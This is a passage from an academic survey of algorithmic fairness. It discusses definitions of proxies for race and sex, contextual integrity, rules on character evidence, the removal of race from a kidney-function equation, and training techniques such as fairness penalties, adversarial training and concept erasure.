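$$\frac{|P(X=x \mid A=a) - P(X=x \mid Y=y, A=a)|}{sd(X)} < \varepsilon$$

Here $X$ is the sensitive attribute, $A$ represents the allowed inputs, $sd(X)$ is the standard deviation of $X$, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold the regulator sets. If the lender has no allowed inputs, learning that someone lives in the South raises the chance that she belongs to the second group from 0.5 to 0.8. Dividing this increase of 0.3 by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.6, so the zip code fails if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.6.

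The regulator also has to check combinations of inputs. Chockler and Halpern imagine that men and women are equally likely to own pets, but that pet ownership is correlated with salary among men and not among women. Pet ownership alone then can't be used to predict a person's sex, but pet ownership combined with salary can.

Their test doesn't require an arrow from the attribute to the proxy, so it counts the parents' religion as a proxy. But like the association test, it gives the same result in both versions of the lending example, because it doesn't depend on why default rates are higher in the South.

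### What the word is for

Hellman argues that we can't choose among these definitions by thinking harder about the word "proxy", because each describes a way people use it. When we ask whether the support group is a proxy for genetic information, Hellman thinks we are really asking whether the law should treat a decision based on membership as if it were based on genes. Calling a feature a proxy in this sense means that the decision-maker needs as strong a justification for using it as for using the protected attribute itself, but it doesn't make the use wrong.

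Voting shows why this depends on context, since who may stand in for a voter depends on what voting is for. A club member who can't attend a meeting may appoint another member, in writing, as her proxy, whether or not the two usually vote alike. Suppose instead that the club's president chooses who votes in her place. That person may be a proxy under the club's rules, but shouldn't count as one if voting matters because members should decide for themselves.

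To identify proxies in discrimination, Hellman says, we first need to know what it means to treat someone worse "because of" her race. Suppose an employer sincerely rejects race as a consideration, but unconsciously sees a Black candidate as less qualified. If discrimination depends on the reasons the employer recognises, he hasn't discriminated by race. On this view, only the intentional definition of a proxy can be right, and a model can hardly ever use a proxy unless somebody tells it to. If discrimination depends on what caused the decision, he has discriminated, and the statistical and historical definitions could also be right.

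Hellman argues that certain traits are protected because treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by the first letter of their surname. A neutral feature should therefore count as a proxy if race or sex helps to cause the decision through it and using it conveys a similar message to using race or sex directly. Rejecting Wellesley graduates conveys much the same message as rejecting women, so Hellman counts the college as a proxy. Zip code is a less clear case, but it plausibly qualifies because people associate excluding neighbourhoods with a history of excluding races.

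A feature can be a proxy under the intentional definition but not on Hellman's view. Suppose a university favours applicants whose parents didn't go to college because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students. The university chose the feature for its link to race, and in a July 2025 memorandum the US Attorney General says that neutral criteria chosen in this way violate federal law. Hellman thinks the preference isn't a proxy in the sense that matters, because it is much less likely to demean anyone than selecting by race.

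Johnson thinks we can say what a proxy is without deciding what the law should do about it. But Johnson does this by looking for cases that feel "morally dubious", and Hellman replies that these judgments may only reflect our views about which features to treat like race or sex. Hellman's reply seems right to me, and it also explains why people can agree on every number in the lending table and still disagree about whether the zip code is a proxy.

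Hellman's theory of why traits are protected is less convincing for genetic information. Prince and Schwarcz argue that anti-discrimination laws can also serve to share risks across society and avoid discouraging valuable behaviour. If we protect genetic information so that people with high-risk genes can afford insurance and aren't afraid to get tested, charging support-group members more defeats that purpose, whether or not it demeans them. Different protected traits may therefore need different definitions of a proxy. This supports Hellman's claim that the definition depends on a theory of discrimination, but suggests that no single theory works for every trait.

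### Can a proxy be part of race?

All these definitions assume that race is separate from its proxies. Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, argues that many features now called proxies helped to create the racial categories. In nineteenth-century disputes over a person's race, American courts looked at hair texture and the shape of the nose. Census takers were told to classify people of mixed Native American and white descent partly by where they lived. Such people counted as white if they lived among white people and in the same manner, and as "Indian" if they lived among Native Americans.

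In the 1920s, the Supreme Court considered whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India who had served in the US military, was white and could therefore become a citizen. The question before the Court mentioned his caste, blood and birthplace. The Court ruled that he wasn't white, citing common knowledge as its reason.

Gamal finds modern courts no more consistent about proxies. Hawaii let only descendants of people who lived there in 1778 vote for certain officials. The Supreme Court called ancestry a proxy for race, although a mostly white person with one such ancestor could vote and a Polynesian person without one could not. Yet a federal appeals court refused to treat a company's ban on dreadlocks as racial discrimination, because hairstyles can be changed. Gamal points out that a trait can be unchangeable without defining a race, as eye colour is.

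This history creates a problem for training a model with the race field and then averaging over it, a remedy meant to estimate what zip code contributes apart from race. In the lender's new example, the method would keep the 4 points that come from place and discard the 6 that come from group. Gamal doesn't dispute the arithmetic but argues that the separation makes little sense if residence is one of the things that historically made someone a member of the group. A developer who calls the result race-neutral has taken a position on what race is, usually without defending it.

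Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued similarly about counterfactuals, saying that the supposed effects of race are part of what race is. Gamal's version seems most persuasive against claims to have removed race from a model. It is a weaker objection to measuring disparities, because the lender still turns away 80 percent of the people recorded as members of the second group, however the categories came about. Gamal also doesn't object to recording race by asking people.

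Hellman offers a way to avoid part of the dispute. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the law should treat the refusal as discrimination against disabled people, whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. The same would hold for a zip code that qualified as a proxy for race. What race consists of would still matter for features that are arguably part of race but fail the chosen definition of a proxy, as locked hair did in the appeals court.

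## How do particular fields decide which information is relevant?

A flood insurer needs to know where a house stands, because flood risk varies from street to street and the house can't move. A mortgage lender also has a reason to consider location, because the house is security for the loan and its resale value depends on the neighbourhood. But American lenders used to refuse loans in whole neighbourhoods because of the race of the people living there, so borrowers have grounds for suspicion that flood insurance customers mostly lack. A university has a weaker reason than either to consider location. If students from one zip code tend to drop out, rejecting an applicant because she lives there holds her neighbours' records against her, when the university is supposed to judge her own work.

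An insurer may use zip codes and a lender may not. The purposes of their decisions explain this difference better than the statistical test that Sargeant and Magnusson suggest for legitimate features, which couldn't account for it. On this view, whether information is appropriate depends on the practice in which someone uses it. *Choosing how to discriminate* applies this view to private insurance and proposes choosing fairness goals specifically for that business, because discrimination and inaccurate predictions have different consequences there than in other sectors.

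Even within one practice, whether a decision should use a piece of information can depend on the inference drawn from it. A university that shouldn't hold a zip code against an applicant might still use it to recognise that she earned her grades at a badly funded school.

### Spheres and flows

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods call for different principles of distribution. Medical care should go to the sick, for example, and public office to the qualified. Injustice arises when success in one sphere, typically making money, brings advantages in the others. Failure in one sphere can likewise bring disadvantages in others. *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* describes how credit reports have moved from lending into job applications, hospital billing and insurance. Someone who falls behind on a loan may then pay more for insurance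 and find it harder to get work, which makes the next loan harder to repay.

Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) applied Walzer's idea to information. Its theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting. Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) gives the example of a patient, who can be expected to tell a doctor about her physical condition but not her salary. A borrower can generally be expected to tell a lender about her salary but not her physical condition.

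In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a complete norm has five parameters. The table applies them to our applicant's repayment history, first when she asks for a loan and then when she applies for a job.

| Parameter | Loan | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The applicant | The applicant |
| Sender | Credit bureau | Credit bureau |
| Recipient | Lender | Employer |
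| Type of information | Repayment history | Repayment history |
| Transmission principle (the condition on the flow) | She agrees, in order to borrow | She agrees, in order to be considered |

Asking whether repayment history is "private" would not distinguish these cases, because both involve the same type of information. Asking only whether she consented would not distinguish them either.

Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, on the grounds that they usually represent a settled compromise between many interests. A new practice can still replace an old norm. To decide whether it should, we compare how each affects people's interests, fits with general values such as freedom and fairness, and serves the purposes of the setting. Patients who expect their doctors to pass on their secrets may lie or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. But the same purpose can justify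 telling public health officials about an infectious patient who would prefer that nobody knew.

The theory concerns where information goes, but the lender's problem is mainly how to use information it already has. Suppose the applicant's bank sees payments to a cancer clinic in her current account. The bank received this information properly, but that doesn't mean it may use the information to price her loan. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped develop the association-and-influence test for proxies, has urged adding use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded.

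A model can also infer facts that nobody disclosed. Nissenbaum retells a story about a priest at a party who mentions that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest and reveals that he was that first person. The two remarks together identify the guest as a murderer, though neither does so alone. Norms for the separate facts may not be adequate for what someone can infer from them. Mouse clicks and raw GPS coordinates are a harder case because they have no settled meaning in any context, so no norm covers them.

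### What a jury may not infer

Evidence law is a much more detailed system for keeping informative facts out of a decision. Its starting point is generous. Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains how some theorists express this as a likelihood ratio:

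$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H')}$$

Here $E$ is the evidence, $H$ is the prosecution's account and $H'$ is the defence's. Evidence is relevant if the ratio differs from 1. Suppose 30 percent of burglars have an earlier burglary conviction, compared with 3 percent of innocent people who might have been charged instead. The ratio is then 10, so a model that predicted guilt would give an earlier conviction a lot of weight.

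The U.S. Code's *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (2015) prohibits using a person's character, or past wrongs that reveal it, to show that he acted in character on a particular occasion. The prosecutor may still use a past act for other purposes, such as proving motive, opportunity or identity. For example, in a burglary case, evidence that the defendant stole a key to the house a week earlier shows that he could get in. In criminal cases the defendant may also offer evidence of his own good character, but the prosecutor can then rebut it.

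Lenders use a person's past behavior to predict what she will do next, an inference that Rule 404 forbids at trial. The norm also changes within the criminal courts, because a bail decision concerns what the defendant might do rather than what he did. In the bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 94 percent of the online workers thought it fair to consider a defendant's own criminal history.

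*Statistical Evidence* (2022) divides the reasons for excluding evidence into reasons of accuracy and reasons of policy. The official notes to Rule 404 include both kinds. They quote a California commission's view that character evidence proves little, may be very prejudicial and distracts jurors from what happened. The commission also feared that character evidence lets jurors "reward the good man to punish the bad man" whatever the evidence shows.

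Cardiff University's *Legal Character Evidence Prohibitions and the Opacity of Character* defends excluding character evidence on grounds of accuracy, arguing that such evidence is less reliable than people realise and that they give it too much weight. Smith and Gardiner (2021) note that situationists can easily justify exclusion because they think conduct depends largely on circumstances and little on character. Exclusion is harder to justify for virtue ethicists, who take character seriously, but Smith and Gardiner offer a defence on their behalf.

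These reasons have different implications for a model. If the only problem is that jurors overestimate the value of a criminal record, a well-calibrated model could use the record safely, because training would give it about the weight the data support. But if a court should punish people for what they did and not for the sort of people they are, better calibration doesn't make it appropriate to use the record.

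*The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* (Goode, 2024) argues that the rule shouldn't apply in civil cases. *Character Assassination* argues that it is too weak in criminal ones, because many federal appeals courts freely admit defendants' past misconduct despite the ban. This weakness is predictable because the rule forbids an inference but not the underlying fact. Once jurors have heard about the stolen key, nobody can check whether they also concluded that the defendant is a thief by nature.

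### Five hundred and one gatecrashers

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid to get in. There were no tickets, and nobody can identify who paid. The organisers sue one spectator. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent, and in a civil case the organisers usually have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not. Most people still think the organisers should lose. If they could win this case, they could win against all 1,000 spectators and collect from the 499 who had paid.

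The puzzle is about whether the statistic is enough for a verdict, not whether the court may hear it. (Rule 404, by contrast, keeps evidence out.) According to *Statistical Evidence*, most legal scholars and philosophers agree that statistics alone shouldn't decide a case, but they disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the main explanations:

- The evidence is suspiciously thin, so the court should lower its estimate. This makes sense if the organisers failed to look for witnesses, but in the example there is nothing more to find.
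- The choice of group is arbitrary, since the spectator also belongs to other groups, such as people with no history of trespassing. Critics reply that this affects all evidence. We trust an eyewitness because of how often witnesses of some kind are right.
- A verdict based on attendance gives nobody a reason to pay, because it treats those who paid and those who didn't alike.
- A verdict requires knowledge, and a high probability isn't knowledge. People who hold a losing lottery ticket don't know that it will lose until the draw.

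A minority think our intuition against relying on statistics is mistaken, because eyewitnesses are often wrong and relying more on statistics should make verdicts more accurate. Courts do accept some statistical evidence. Some American appeals courts have upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on a DNA match found by searching a database.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers whether evidence that a defendant fits a profile is also unfair. Suppose a prosecutor treats a defendant's past exposure to violence as a sign of guilt. If social processes expose people of some races or classes to more violence, those people face a greater risk of conviction, which the paper counts as a violation of equal protection. It says exposure to violence could be used as evidence if no such processes existed.

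The argument about incentives seems the most useful for lending. The zip-code model gives a Southerner who pays every bill the same forecast of 18 percent as one who pays none, so it gives her no reason to pay. A model that uses repayment history does give her a reason, which is one reason to prefer repayment history even though, in the lender's diagram, neither feature causes default.

### What the public thinks is relevant

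Lending has no equivalent of the rules of evidence, but we can ask people what information they would accept. In the bail survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also had respondents rate each kind of information on eight properties, using seven-point scales. The table gives the factor by which the odds of a respondent judging the information "fair" changed with each extra point.

| Property of the information | Change in odds |
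|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | × 1.29 |
| Can be assessed reliably | × 1.27 |
| Within the person's control | × 1.18 |
| Private | × 0.95 |
| Its use could cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |
| Its use could harm protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Caused by membership of a protected group | × 1.03 (not significant) |

The researchers then trained a simple model on half of the responses to predict whether a person would call a feature fair, given that person's ratings of the feature on eight properties. It was right 88 percent of the time for the online workers and 87 percent for the other 380 respondents, who were chosen to resemble the US population. Always guessing "fair" would have been right 57 percent of the time for the online workers. People therefore seem to use the properties to judge fairness in similar ways, and to disagree mostly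 about which properties a feature has.

That is encouraging if evidence can settle whether a feature is, for example, reliable. But relevance has by far the largest effect, and calling a feature "relevant for making this decision" comes close to judging that it should be used. Someone who dislikes the use of school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason. A separate group that rated the properties without being asked about fairness gave nearly the same ratings, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

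Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, tested more directly whether the same information is acceptable in different fields. A nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults considered a car insurer and a lender, each with 16 kinds of data. Kiviat told them that, according to the companies' analysis, every kind helped predict claims or missed payments.

| Share calling it somewhat or very fair | Car insurer | Lender |
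|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |

Few respondents thought that predicting the outcome was enough to justify using a piece of data. Those who defended its use usually explained how it was connected to the outcome. They reasoned, for instance, that someone who pays the cable bill on time will probably repay a loan, and that someone careless with money may drive carelessly too. Those who objected mainly complained that the data lumped together people who deserved different treatment. Half of respondents thought it fair for an insurer to track how hard people brake and turn, but only about 30 percent accepted tracking when they drive. One respondent said that a person out at night "might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer".

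Kiviat found the same pattern among politicians in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), a study of the dispute over credit scores in car insurance. Policymakers resisted when the scores penalized people for things that weren't their fault. The Society Pages reports that some sought exemptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. Such exemptions keep the credit score as a feature but change how it is interpreted for people it misdescribes.

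### Writing the norms down

Legislators sometimes turn such judgements into a fixed list. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, American insurers selling health cover to individuals and small employers may vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, where the customer lives and whether the policy covers a family. They can charge older adults at most three times as much as young ones, and smokers at most one and a half times as much as non-smokers. They can't charge people more for having diabetes, even if it predicts claims well.

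In 1988, California voters approved Proposition 103, which requires car insurance premiums to depend mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, in that order of importance. The state's insurance commissioner may allow other factors that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss.

Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, lenders must assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. They may not take information from social networks or use the special categories of data in EU privacy law, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation.

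Our lender could apply part of this directive without any theory of fairness. It would exclude race and allow income, and repayment history also seems safe to use. Phone brand and zip code are less certain, since someone has to decide whether they count as information about an applicant's finances and whether the lender needs them.

Lists are precise enough for a regulator to check against a model's inputs, but they cover only what people thought of when writing them. A list of permitted factors excludes any new kind of data, even if it is useful and fair, while a list of barred factors allows it even if it is neither. California's list, for example, predates devices that record how hard a driver brakes. Permitted factors can also reveal forbidden information, as when a customer's address indicates their race. And a list written for one decision doesn't restrict others. An insurer that can't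 charge sick people more may still try to deter them by covering their drugs poorly.

### Taking race out of a kidney test

Medical experts recently reversed their decision to include race in a formula for estimating kidney function. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, along with age and sex, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured kidney function than others with the same creatinine level.

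A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so the adjustment, which raised Black patients' estimates, could delay their treatment. In the United States, patients who aren't yet on dialysis can start earning waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. If a patient who wasn't Black had an estimate of 18, a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex would have had an estimate of 20.9 and not yet qualified.

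In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. Inker, Eneanyi and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared estimates from the old and new equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation's estimates were typically 3.7 units too high for Black participants and 0.5 too high for others. The new equation's estimates were typically 3.6 units too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for others.

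The difference between the groups' typical errors therefore grew from 3.2 units to 7.5, so the old equation does better by a standard that compares errors across groups. There are other reasons to prefer the new one: race is a social category and a crude guide to anyone's biology, and overestimating the kidney function of Black patients delayed care for a group that already had more kidney failure. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, was a better remedy, because equations that included it were more accurate without race and had smaller differences between groups. As with the lender's savings rule, measuring something more informative reduced the need to choose between accuracy and fairness.

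From January 2023, the American transplant network required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates who had qualified late because of the old equation. By mid-March 2024, according to network figures reported by the Associated Press, more than 14,300 candidates had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time, and over 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Donor kidneys are scarce, so some other patients presumably waited longer. Lower estimates of kidney function can also lead doctors to reduce doses or avoid certain drugs, which doesn't always help the patient.

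### Whose norms are they?

A careful profession accepted the kidney adjustment for years, so a criterion based only on the field's norms would have allowed it. Norms also vary a good deal. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the world's legal systems share no common approach to evidence.

Rules on character evidence can also favour insiders. *A New Baseline for Character Evidence* (2023) argues that the American rules best suit a middle-class white man with no convictions who dresses and behaves as expected in court. The rules protect him from evidence about his character, and his appearance gives jurors no reason to doubt his character. Other defendants may get the same formal protection, but jurors can still judge their character by how they look.

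Nissenbaum accepts that powerful people may have shaped an established norm, but argues that comparing the norm with the purposes of the practice is as likely as any method to reveal their influence. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, doubts that this comparison would work in court. Defenders of contextual integrity liken Google's search engine to a public library, where readers expect confidentiality. Google could instead describe its users as consumers of a service or an audience for advertisers. A judge who tried to be neutral would have to choose between these descriptions, then weigh freedom, efficiency, security and other values without a fixed ranking. Companies can afford to keep litigating, and a practice that survives may eventually become the norm by which judges assess the next one. Diamantis doesn't claim that any rival theory is better.

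Asking the public avoids some of this dependence on insiders, but Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, warn against treating acceptance as proof that a system's power over people is legitimate. People become reluctant to question systems they use every day, and can't easily judge ones whose workings are secret. Public opinion is also open to persuasion. In the dispute over credit scores, insurers gave a statistical pattern a moral explanation by repeatedly telling policymakers that a good score was a sign of personal responsibility.

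Outsiders can also challenge a field's norms. Katzenstein's *Race(d) Futures* studies how anti-racist movements challenged racial inequality in American housing finance and insurance. Such challenges are easier when a norm has a stated purpose, because critics can show that the norm doesn't serve it. The kidney equation, for example, was supposed to help doctors treat patients in time, but it delayed treatment for many Black patients.

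Deciding which information is relevant is harder when people disagree about the purpose of the decision. Our lender might say that lending means pricing risk, which makes anything that predicts default relevant, including the zip code. The applicant might say that it means judging whether she can be trusted to repay, so her neighbours' defaults are irrelevant. Both are reasonable descriptions of what lenders do.

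## What does it take to train a model against a criterion?

Suppose the lender and its critics agreed on a criterion. The lender would still have to express it as a number, because a training program can only raise or lower numbers. The usual method adds a penalty to the average loss $L(f)$ from ordinary training:

$$\min_f \; L(f) + \lambda P(f)$$

Here $P(f)$ measures how badly the model $f$ violates the criterion, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up to reduce the violation. If $\lambda$ is zero, the result is the ordinary model.

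In the first lending example, zip code matters only as a sign of group membership. If the penalty is the squared gap between the two groups' average forecasts, the best forecasts are $15 + d$ percent for the South and $15 - d$ percent for the North, where $d = 3/(1 + 1.44\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | South | North | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 13.8% | 1.5 points |
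| 10 | 15.2% | 14.8% | 0.2 points |

Closing the gap makes the forecasts nearly useless here because zip code is the model's only input. Two developers who agree on the criterion can still build quite different models by choosing different values of $\lambda$. The lender could instead minimise the loss while keeping the gap below a limit, but somebody must still choose that limit.

### What each criterion needs

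| Criterion | What the penalty measures | What someone must supply first |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the attribute | Nothing; the lender deletes the field | A list of protected attributes |
| Using only causes | Reliance on features that aren't causes, or on relationships that change between environments | A causal diagram, or data from several environments |
| Counterfactual fairness | The gap between each person's forecast and the one they would have got in the other group | Group data and a causal diagram with equations |
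| Path-specific fairness | The effect of group membership along forbidden routes | The same, plus a judgement about each route |
| Demographic parity | The gap between the groups' forecasts or approval rates | Group data and a tolerance |
| Disparate impact | The gap in approval rates | Group data, a threshold for a gap that matters, and a judgement about what justifies it |
| Conditional estimation parity | The gap in average error among people with the same legitimate features | Group data, a list of legitimate features, and an estimate of true risk |
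| No proxies, by association and influence | How far any quantity inside the model exceeds both limits | Group data, two thresholds, and a judgement about which proxies are acceptable |
| A field's norms | Reliance on features the field considers irrelevant | Marks showing which features those are, perhaps case by case |

Most of these penalties require data on the protected attribute, even if the finished model never receives it. No penalty corresponds to the intentional definition of a proxy, because a training program can't detect why somebody chose a feature.

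### When accuracy alone makes a model respond to race

Before adding a penalty, a developer may want to know whether ordinary training would produce a model that violates the criterion. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that needs only a causal diagram. The developer adds the model's prediction to the diagram, with an arrow from each input, and then deletes the arrow from any input that can't help predict the outcome once the other inputs are known. If no directed route then leads from race to the prediction, at least one of the most accurate models does not respond to changes in race. If a route remains, the diagram is compatible with a world in which all the most accurate models respond to race. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, and prove that a protected attribute has one exactly when all the most accurate models are counterfactually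 unfair.

In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, which affects the quality of her education and so her grades. Gender affects none of these. A badly trained model could respond to either trait, but training for accuracy creates an incentive to respond only to race, through the school. Removing the school from the inputs removes this incentive, but leaves only gender, which doesn't predict grades, so every applicant gets the same forecast.

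The lender is in the same position, because every feature it has is a descendant of group membership. Even if the lender could see both income and savings, so that the group field added nothing, an accurate model would still respond to group membership through them. The test can't measure how strong the response is, and its result depends on the diagram being right.

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, ask when training makes a gap wider than it was in the data. They compare the gap in average predictions with the gap in average outcomes:

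$$|E(\hat{Y} \mid a_1) - E(\hat{Y} \mid a_0)| - |E(Y \mid a_1) - E(Y \mid a_0)|$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the two groups. A positive result means that the model introduced some of the disparity.

Forcing a model to give a yes-or-no answer can easily turn a small difference between groups into a large one. Suppose 80 percent of male applicants for a job have maths degrees and 20 percent have statistics degrees, with the proportions reversed for women. On the hiring test, 51 percent of mathematicians and 49 percent of statisticians pass, so the pass rates for men and women differ by 1.2 points. A model that must predict "pass" or "fail" is most accurate when it passes every mathematician and fails every statistician, but its predicted pass rates for men and women then differ by 60 points. Similarly, when the lender refuses everyone whose forecast default risk is above 15 percent, refusal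 rates differ by 60 points between groups whose default rates differ by 10.

A model that gives probabilities can also introduce a gap, but under narrower conditions. With squared error and similar losses, maximizing accuracy can require introducing a gap only if the group isn't an input and knowing it would improve the forecast. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a music course. Equal numbers of men and women have high aptitude, and half of each sex pass the final test. A biased initial test passes every man with high aptitude but only 90 percent of women with high aptitude. A model given only the initial result forecasts a 90.5 percent chance of passing the final test for those who passed the initial one and about 10 percent for those who failed it. Since fewer women passed the initial test, their average forecast is 4 percentage points lower, even though both sexes pass the final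 test at the same rate.

Adding the student's sex as an input removes the gap. The forecast for women who failed the first test rises to 14 percent, because the test missed some talented women. The forecast for women who passed falls very slightly, to 90.3 percent. Ashurst and colleagues prove that giving the model the protected attribute always removes this incentive under such losses. The guarantee doesn't extend to yes-or-no decisions. With the group field, the lender's forecasts are 10 and 20 percent, so a lender using a cutoff of 15 percent would refuse the entire second group.

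The conditions can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random causal models that met the conditions for squared-error-type losses, and 16 percent of them had an introduced gap of more than one point.

An acceptable causal route can also carry an unacceptable effect. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, reviewers think maths and statistics degrees are equally good and give each a score of 5, but then add a point for men and subtract one for women. Four fifths of the mathematicians are men and four fifths of the statisticians are women, so a model that sees only the degree learns to score maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4. An auditor who had approved the route through degree would find nothing wrong, although the model is marking statisticians down because most of them are women. Ashurst and colleagues warn that a penalty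 on the direct effect of sex could move the effect onto an approved route in this way.

### Constraining the outputs

The penalty on the gap between average forecasts is an output constraint. During training, the program computes the model's outputs for each group, measures the difference and adjusts the model to shrink it. The group isn't an input to the model, so the lender can discard that field after training. Approval rates are harder to constrain than forecasts because they change only when somebody crosses the cutoff. A small adjustment to the model usually leaves them unchanged, so the program can't use them to work out which adjustments would reduce the gap. Developers therefore penalise a smoother quantity, such as the correlation between group and score.

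This reduces the disparity and still treats people with identical forms identically, but it can go badly wrong. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show this in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* by simulating 2,000 job applicants at a company that had always hired on work experience alone. The women had about 5 years of experience on average and the men about 11, so the company had hired far more men. The women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring.

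They then trained a model to predict hiring while equalising the hiring rates of men and women. The model did not take sex as an input, so it nearly equalised the rates by favouring applicants whose data resembled women's, particularly those with long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the company would have hired in the past, because their hair was short. It also accepted some men with too little experience because their hair was long.

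They found the same thing in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Sex was hard to predict from the remaining features (AUC 0.59), but the constraint still mostly helped applicants whose features resembled those of women and hurt those whose features resembled those of men. Of the 43 people it newly rejected, 5 were women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model can reach parity by favouring applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. This would put a woman in machine learning at a disadvantage because fewer other women had chosen her field.

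Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to reach a given gap in selection rates is to rank applicants by their predicted chance of success and use a separate cutoff for each group. In the admissions data, women's admission rate was 71.4 percent of men's under the ordinary model and could be raised to at most 77.6 percent under the constraint. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3 percent at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100 percent with a further loss of less than one point of accuracy. Separate cutoffs also keep the best-qualified women ahead of other women, which the hair-length model did not do.

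But separate cutoffs explicitly treat people differently by sex, which the law often forbids. The constrained model formally avoids this. However, Lipton and colleagues point out that if its other features reveal sex completely, a flexible enough model can reproduce any rule that uses sex directly. A developer even has a reason to add features that predict sex and nothing else, such as hair length, because they make the constraint easier to satisfy. I find this the most troubling part of the result, because the formal rule against using sex creates that incentive.

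### Hiding the group inside the model

Other methods try to remove information about the group from the model itself. In adversarial training, the lender trains a second network, called the adversary, to guess each applicant's group from the main model's output or internal state. The two networks take turns. The adversary adjusts its settings to lower its own loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, and the main model then adjusts its settings to lower

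$$L(f) - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

so the main model does better when the adversary does worse. In the first lending example, an adversary that sees a forecast of 18 percent can guess "second group" and be right 80 percent of the time. Only identical forecasts for South and North would reduce it to guessing. If the adversary also sees whether each borrower defaulted, the training pushes toward equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

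A small adversary network may fail to find information that a larger one could still extract, so an adversary's failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent when the adversary is less capable.

Concept erasure works on a model that already exists. Suppose the model turns each applicant into a list of internal numbers $h$, and let $w$ be the direction from one group's average to the other's, scaled to length 1. The developer replaces $h$ with

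$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

and then uses or refits the final layer. If the groups' averages are $(2, 5)$ and $(6, 5)$, this sets the first number to zero for everybody. The groups now have the same average, so a linear formula can't separate them. A more flexible model might. If the second number is always 5 in one group but either 0 or 10 in the other, their averages match and anyone can still tell them apart. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem when they erased race from chest X-ray models.

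Erasure can also remove too much. If the first number recorded income as well, that information is lost. A model may not use everything that can be recovered from it, so the developer still has to test its outputs after erasure.

### Penalising reliance on marked features

A developer who knows which features shouldn't matter can penalise the model for responding to them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark feature $d$ as irrelevant to case $n$ by setting $A_{nd} = 1$, and leave $A_{nd} = 0$ otherwise. Besides a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing large, training minimises

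$$\sum_n \ell(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$. The derivative measures how much the outputs change when the marked feature changes slightly, so the penalty is zero if the model ignores the feature near every marked case.

The researchers tried this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square added in one corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in testing it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6 percent right in training and 55 percent in testing. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the same as a network trained on images without squares.

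Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda$ by checking accuracy on held-back data, but if that data contained the same misleading squares, the check would favour the network that used them. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two parts of the formula are about the same size. Setting $\lambda$ ten times too high or too low made little difference.

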